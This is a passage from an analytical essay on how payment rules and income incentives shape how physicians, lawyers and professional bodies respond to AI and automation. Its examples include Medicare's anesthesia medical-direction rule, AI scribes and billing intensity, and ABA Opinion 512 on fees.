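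FindLaw's *Conditions for payment* lists seven things the federal rule requires the anesthesiologist to do for each patient. They include examining the patient beforehand, prescribing the anesthesia plan, taking part in the most demanding stages (usually putting the patient under and waking them), checking on the patient frequently, and staying close enough to handle an emergency. If the anesthesiologist has more than four cases, Medicare pays only three units per case, plus one for being there when the patient goes under.

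Suppose four patients each need a one-hour operation worth five base units, and Medicare pays $20 a unit. Each case is then worth nine units, or $180.

| Cases at once | Anesthesiologist's fee per case | Anesthesiologist's total for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1, working alone | $180 | $180 |
| 2, directing | $90 | $180 |
| 3, directing | $90 | $270 |
| 4, directing | $90 | $360 |
| 5, supervising | $60–80 | $300–400 |

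Directing four nurses pays an anesthesiologist twice as much as working alone. A fifth case adds little to the total or even lowers it, and the loss is much larger for longer operations because the reduced fee hardly depends on time. If the anesthesiologists' practice employs the nurses, it collects both halves of each fee and pays the nurses a wage.

The limit of four is weak evidence of how many patients one doctor can safely oversee. In *Supervision and Medical Direction Made Simple*, the American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology (AANA) dates the payment rule to 1982 and says the government wanted to curb billing fraud by anesthesiologists. The association represents their competitors, so its account is partisan. But a billing chart from MAANA, another nurse anesthetists' group, quotes a 1998 federal notice stating that "the medical direction requirements are not quality of care standards".

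Once anesthesiologists could bill for directing, they could claim that a physician must direct whoever gives the anesthetic, rather than that a physician must give it. Medicare's safety rules for hospitals are less strict. They require a physician to supervise a nurse anesthetist, but that physician can be the surgeon, and states may opt out. Medicare also pays the full fee when a nurse anesthetist works without medical direction. With direction, the total payment is the same, but half goes to the anesthesiologist.

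Anesthesia Facts' *Efficiency Driven Anesthesia Modeling* (2022), an advocacy paper critical of medical direction, argues that stopping nurses from performing procedures they are qualified for, such as nerve blocks, may give anesthesiologists payment advantages. Patients may also benefit from medical direction, however, because a physician examines each of them and is present at the most dangerous moments. A nurse anesthetist is also far more capable than the Sedasys machine was, so anesthesiologists could accept nurse anesthetists and oppose the machine for reasons of safety as well as income.

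### The same payment applied to AI

Suppose a physician takes 20 minutes to read a scan and earns $100 for it, or $300 an hour. An insurer then applies the anesthesia rule to AI, so the software reads the scan, the physician gets $50 for checking the result, and the software's owner gets the other $50. The physician now earns $50 × 60/*t* an hour, where *t* is the number of minutes each check takes.

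A physician who spends ten minutes on each check still earns $300 an hour. This rises to $600 at five minutes and $3,000 at one minute. Although the fee per case has halved, the physician earns more than before whenever checking takes less than half as long as reading. If the software worked alone, the physician would earn nothing. So on income alone, physicians should prefer supervised AI to both unaided work and autonomous AI.

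This payment would reward the fastest reviewers, who are probably the least careful. A limit of four cases at once wouldn't help, because software finishes a reading in seconds and the cases would rarely overlap. A limit of 12 an hour would work better, since nobody could earn more by spending less than five minutes on each. The insurer could also copy the seven conditions and require the physician to do specific work on every case, such as examining the patient before seeing the software's answer. Anesthesia Facts notes that hospitals and anesthesia groups have faced fraud claims for billing direction without meeting the seven conditions.

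For assistive AI, the current American fee schedule is more favorable to physicians than this example, because they can generally bill the full fee until Medicare revalues the service. In June 2026 the AMA adopted conditions under which autonomous tools work at the treating physician's direction. The conditions don't cover payment, but they would fit very well with a fee for directing AI.

### What physicians earn from AI so far

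In June 2026, JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reported, alongside the new conditions, that 81% of physicians used AI in their work, about double the share in 2023. The figure comes from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February. The survey describes the 81% as "awareness or use" because it includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who said they used at least one tool still nearly doubled, from 38% in 2023 to 72%.

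Physicians most often used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%), while 28% used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Most of this use is far from autonomous medicine. Lawyers seem to have adopted AI more slowly. In 2024, 48% of physicians used at least one AI tool, compared with 30% of respondents to the American Bar Association's technology survey, although the physicians chose from a long list of uses, which may have prompted more of them to say yes.

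Physicians' clearest financial gain from automation comes from AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the note. Insurers pay more for complex visits, and a fuller note can justify a higher billing code. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. Compared with the others, adopters billed an extra 1.81 relative value units a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates.

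The increase came partly from 0.8 more visits a week and partly from 0.04 more units per visit. At about 27 visits a week, the increase per visit would add roughly 1.1 units, more than half of the total. This estimate is rough because the true increase per visit could be half as large or nearly twice as large. Holmgren and colleagues point out that physicians may have provided more care or recorded the same care more accurately, so the increase doesn't mean that they overcharged.

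A larger study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, found a smaller gain. It compared 1,809 adopters of AI scribes with 6,772 other clinicians at five academic medical centres and estimated $167 more revenue a month per adopter, or about $2,000 a year. Scribe makers report much larger gains. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, cites a figure of $1,004 a month from a study of one company's customers, six times the independent estimate.

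A gain of $2,000 or $3,000 a year is small compared with a physician's income, and much of it probably goes to someone else, since only 23% of the physicians in the AMA's survey owned any part of their practice. Doctors could also want a scribe for reasons unrelated to billing. Adopters in Rotenstein and colleagues' study spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled patient care, and a study cited in Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that burnout fell from 52% to 39% among 263 clinicians after a month with a scribe.

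Hospitals have a stronger financial motive. According to *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, vendors that used to market AI scribes as a way to reduce paperwork now also advertise higher revenue.

### Whether AI has raised the bills

Insurers say AI has already cost them a great deal. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports an estimate of about $2.3 billion in extra spending from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company tied to the Blue Cross insurers. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, describes a Blue Cross study that puts the cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population, though hospitals, like insurers, would gain if regulators believed their account.

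The independent evidence doesn't settle the matter. Trilliant Health found that, at six health systems that adopted scribes, the share of established patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But the study had no comparison group, the coding rules changed in 2021, and most scribes arrived near the end of the period. The Government Accountability Office concluded in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that the overall effect on spending was uncertain and that few independent studies had tested the tools' accuracy. A nationwide University of Minnesota study of scribes and spending is due to finish in December 2026.

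Some insurers have not waited for better data and now automatically lower the billing codes on visits that look too expensive, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which brought insurers and hospitals together for a workshop in January 2026. This hurts practices without an AI scribe, many of them small or rural, because their payments are cut even though they never received the extra income a scribe can bring. If insurers keep cutting, physicians may eventually need AI just to earn what they earned before. They would then still have a financial reason to adopt it, even though the profession as a whole no longer profited.

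### Why hourly billing discourages lawyers

Most physicians charge by the service, so finishing sooner lets them see another patient, but it leaves a lawyer who bills by the hour with less to bill. Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, as quoted by Thomson Reuters, lawyers who charge by the hour "must bill for their actual time". The rule comes from a 1993 opinion. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes instructing an AI to draft a document may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent checking the draft, but not for the hours the AI saved.

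Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and takes ten hours to write a brief, so the client pays $4,000. With AI, the job takes three hours, mostly checking, and the client pays $1,200. The lawyer loses $2,800 unless other clients fill the seven free hours. A lawyer with too few clients therefore has a good reason to keep writing briefs without AI.

Law firms lose more than individual lawyers do. A firm might pay a junior lawyer the equivalent of $100 an hour and charge clients $300, making $200 on each hour of that lawyer's work but nothing on an hour that software eliminates. The firm can't easily make up the difference by charging extra for the software. According to Ezel's summary of a 2025 Texas ethics opinion, lawyers may pass on per-use AI fees only at cost.

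Fixed fees reverse the incentive. If the client agrees to pay $3,000 for the brief, the lawyer earns $300 an hour without AI and $1,000 an hour with it, and the client pays less than the original $4,000. But the lawyer now pays for the time spent verifying citations, which the client would pay for under hourly billing. A lawyer who cuts two hours of checking from the three-hour job earns $3,000 an hour, though a judge may later find errors that the checking would have caught.

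The opinion also suggests that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. The law firm Stinson finds this counterintuitive and thinks the market should decide. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* calls the treatment of fees the opinion's most problematic part. Stinson's argument is reasonable where clients can compare prices, as large companies do. Someone getting divorced for the first time probably can't tell whether $3,000 is reasonable for three hours' work, so a limit on flat fees protects that person more.

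The association's rule stops its members from keeping most of the gains from automation, so it is hard to explain as protecting their income. Perversely, though, a lawyer who refuses to use AI can still charge for all ten hours, so the client benefits only if the lawyer chooses to give up income or competitors force the price down. The opinion suggests that competence may one day require AI, which would help close this gap.

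### Owners, founders and professional bodies

Some professionals have much more at stake than a fee. Michael Abràmoff founded the company whose eye-screening system he tested. Garfield.Law's co-founder is a solicitor, and the mathematician who released the Riemann proof works for the company whose AI helped find it. Their expertise probably makes these companies' products better, but they also lend their profession's credibility to products they profit from.

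Professional bodies can have a financial interest in automation. The AMA earns money by licensing its CPT billing codes, so it gains from a code set that covers AI and would lose if developers went to the government for codes instead. This gives it a reason to include autonomous systems in the code set even when some members would rather it didn't. It also works with AI developers on standards through a centre it opened in October 2025, according to JUCM. Many professional bodies sell courses, and 92% of the physicians in the AMA's survey wanted more training in AI. None of this shows that money has changed a particular policy, but a body that charged developers to certify their products would have a much more direct conflict of interest.

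Disclosure rules cover these interests unevenly:

- Medical journals generally require authors to declare financial ties to a product they write about.
- The FDA requires companies to report the financial interests of researchers who run the trials behind an application.
- A federal programme called Open Payments publishes what drug and device makers pay physicians, along with physicians' ownership stakes in those companies. Software that only drafts notes usually isn't a medical device, so a company that sells nothing else is probably outside the programme.
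- Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer who does business with a client must offer fair terms, explain them in writing and get the client's written consent.

Disclosure lets people discount a biased opinion, but they still don't know how much to discount it. Safeguards such as the outside graders in Abràmoff's trial work better. A professional body could similarly exclude members with a stake in AI from votes on its standards, though it would lose some of its best-informed voters.

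### Comparing the cases

We can tell the two explanations of licensing apart only where the evidence favours one response and members' income favours the other.

| Case | Effect on members' income | Evidence for the change at the time | Response | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early mammography software | Raised | Weak, then negative | Radiologists adopted it | Income |
| Two-person cockpits | Threatened jobs | Strong | Pilots' unions resisted | Income |
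| Directing nurse anesthetists | Raised | Long experience | Anesthesiologists accepted it | Unclear |
| Autonomous eye screening | Raised for primary care, mixed for eye specialists | Good | The AMA's panel created a code | Unclear |
| AI scribes | Slightly raised | Good on time saved, thin on accuracy | Physicians adopted them | Unclear |
| Sedasys | Threatened | Limited | Anesthesiologists opposed it | Unclear |
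| Utah's AI renewals | Small threat now, perhaps larger later | Thin | The medical board asked for a suspension | Unclear |
| DoNotPay's courtroom plan | Threatened | None | Bar officials threatened prosecution, according to its founder | Unclear |
| Opinion 512's fee rule | Lowered for hourly work | Not applicable | The ABA applied it to AI | Client protection |
| Computer-checked Riemann proof | Threatened prestige more than pay | Very strong | Mathematicians accepted it in a day | Client protection |

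Income explains the first two cases better than client protection does, though radiologists and pilots also had reasons unrelated to money. Client protection fits the last two better, but neither is a clean test, because the fee rule is older than generative AI and mathematicians don't charge for certifying proofs.

Six of the ten cases fit both explanations. In three of them, the technology was both unproven and a threat, so a selfish profession and a careful one would both have resisted it. In the other three, members gained from technology that was at least partly proven, so both would have accepted it. The table also includes only disputes and products that attracted attention, so a profession that quietly gave up a task to a better machine is less likely to appear. This probably makes professions look more self-interested than they are.

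In these cases, professional bodies have been more cautious than their members and have sometimes restrained them. Individual radiologists bought the mammography software, and individual physicians use AI scribes. The AMA's payment policy sets a standard of evidence that the early mammography software would have failed. But for AI that writes medical records, the use that most directly raises revenue, AMA delegates recommended only training. They may have been lenient because writing notes is among the less dangerous uses of AI in medicine.

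Income seems to move professional bodies from restricting AI to sponsoring it when the AI leaves their members a paid role. There is much less evidence that income leads them to support AI that works without their members, partly because so few members would earn anything from it. The closest example is eye screening, where the clinic that owns the camera collects the fee.

American radiologists may eventually provide a clearer test of whether pay influences a profession's objections to automation, because software that cleared low-risk mammograms alone would reduce their income. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so it is still reasonable to oppose full autonomy on safety grounds. If good trials of screening without a radiologist's review succeeded and radiologists' societies still opposed it, patient safety would be a much weaker explanation for their opposition.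 Medicare could then offer radiologists a fee for directing the software and see whether their objections changed.
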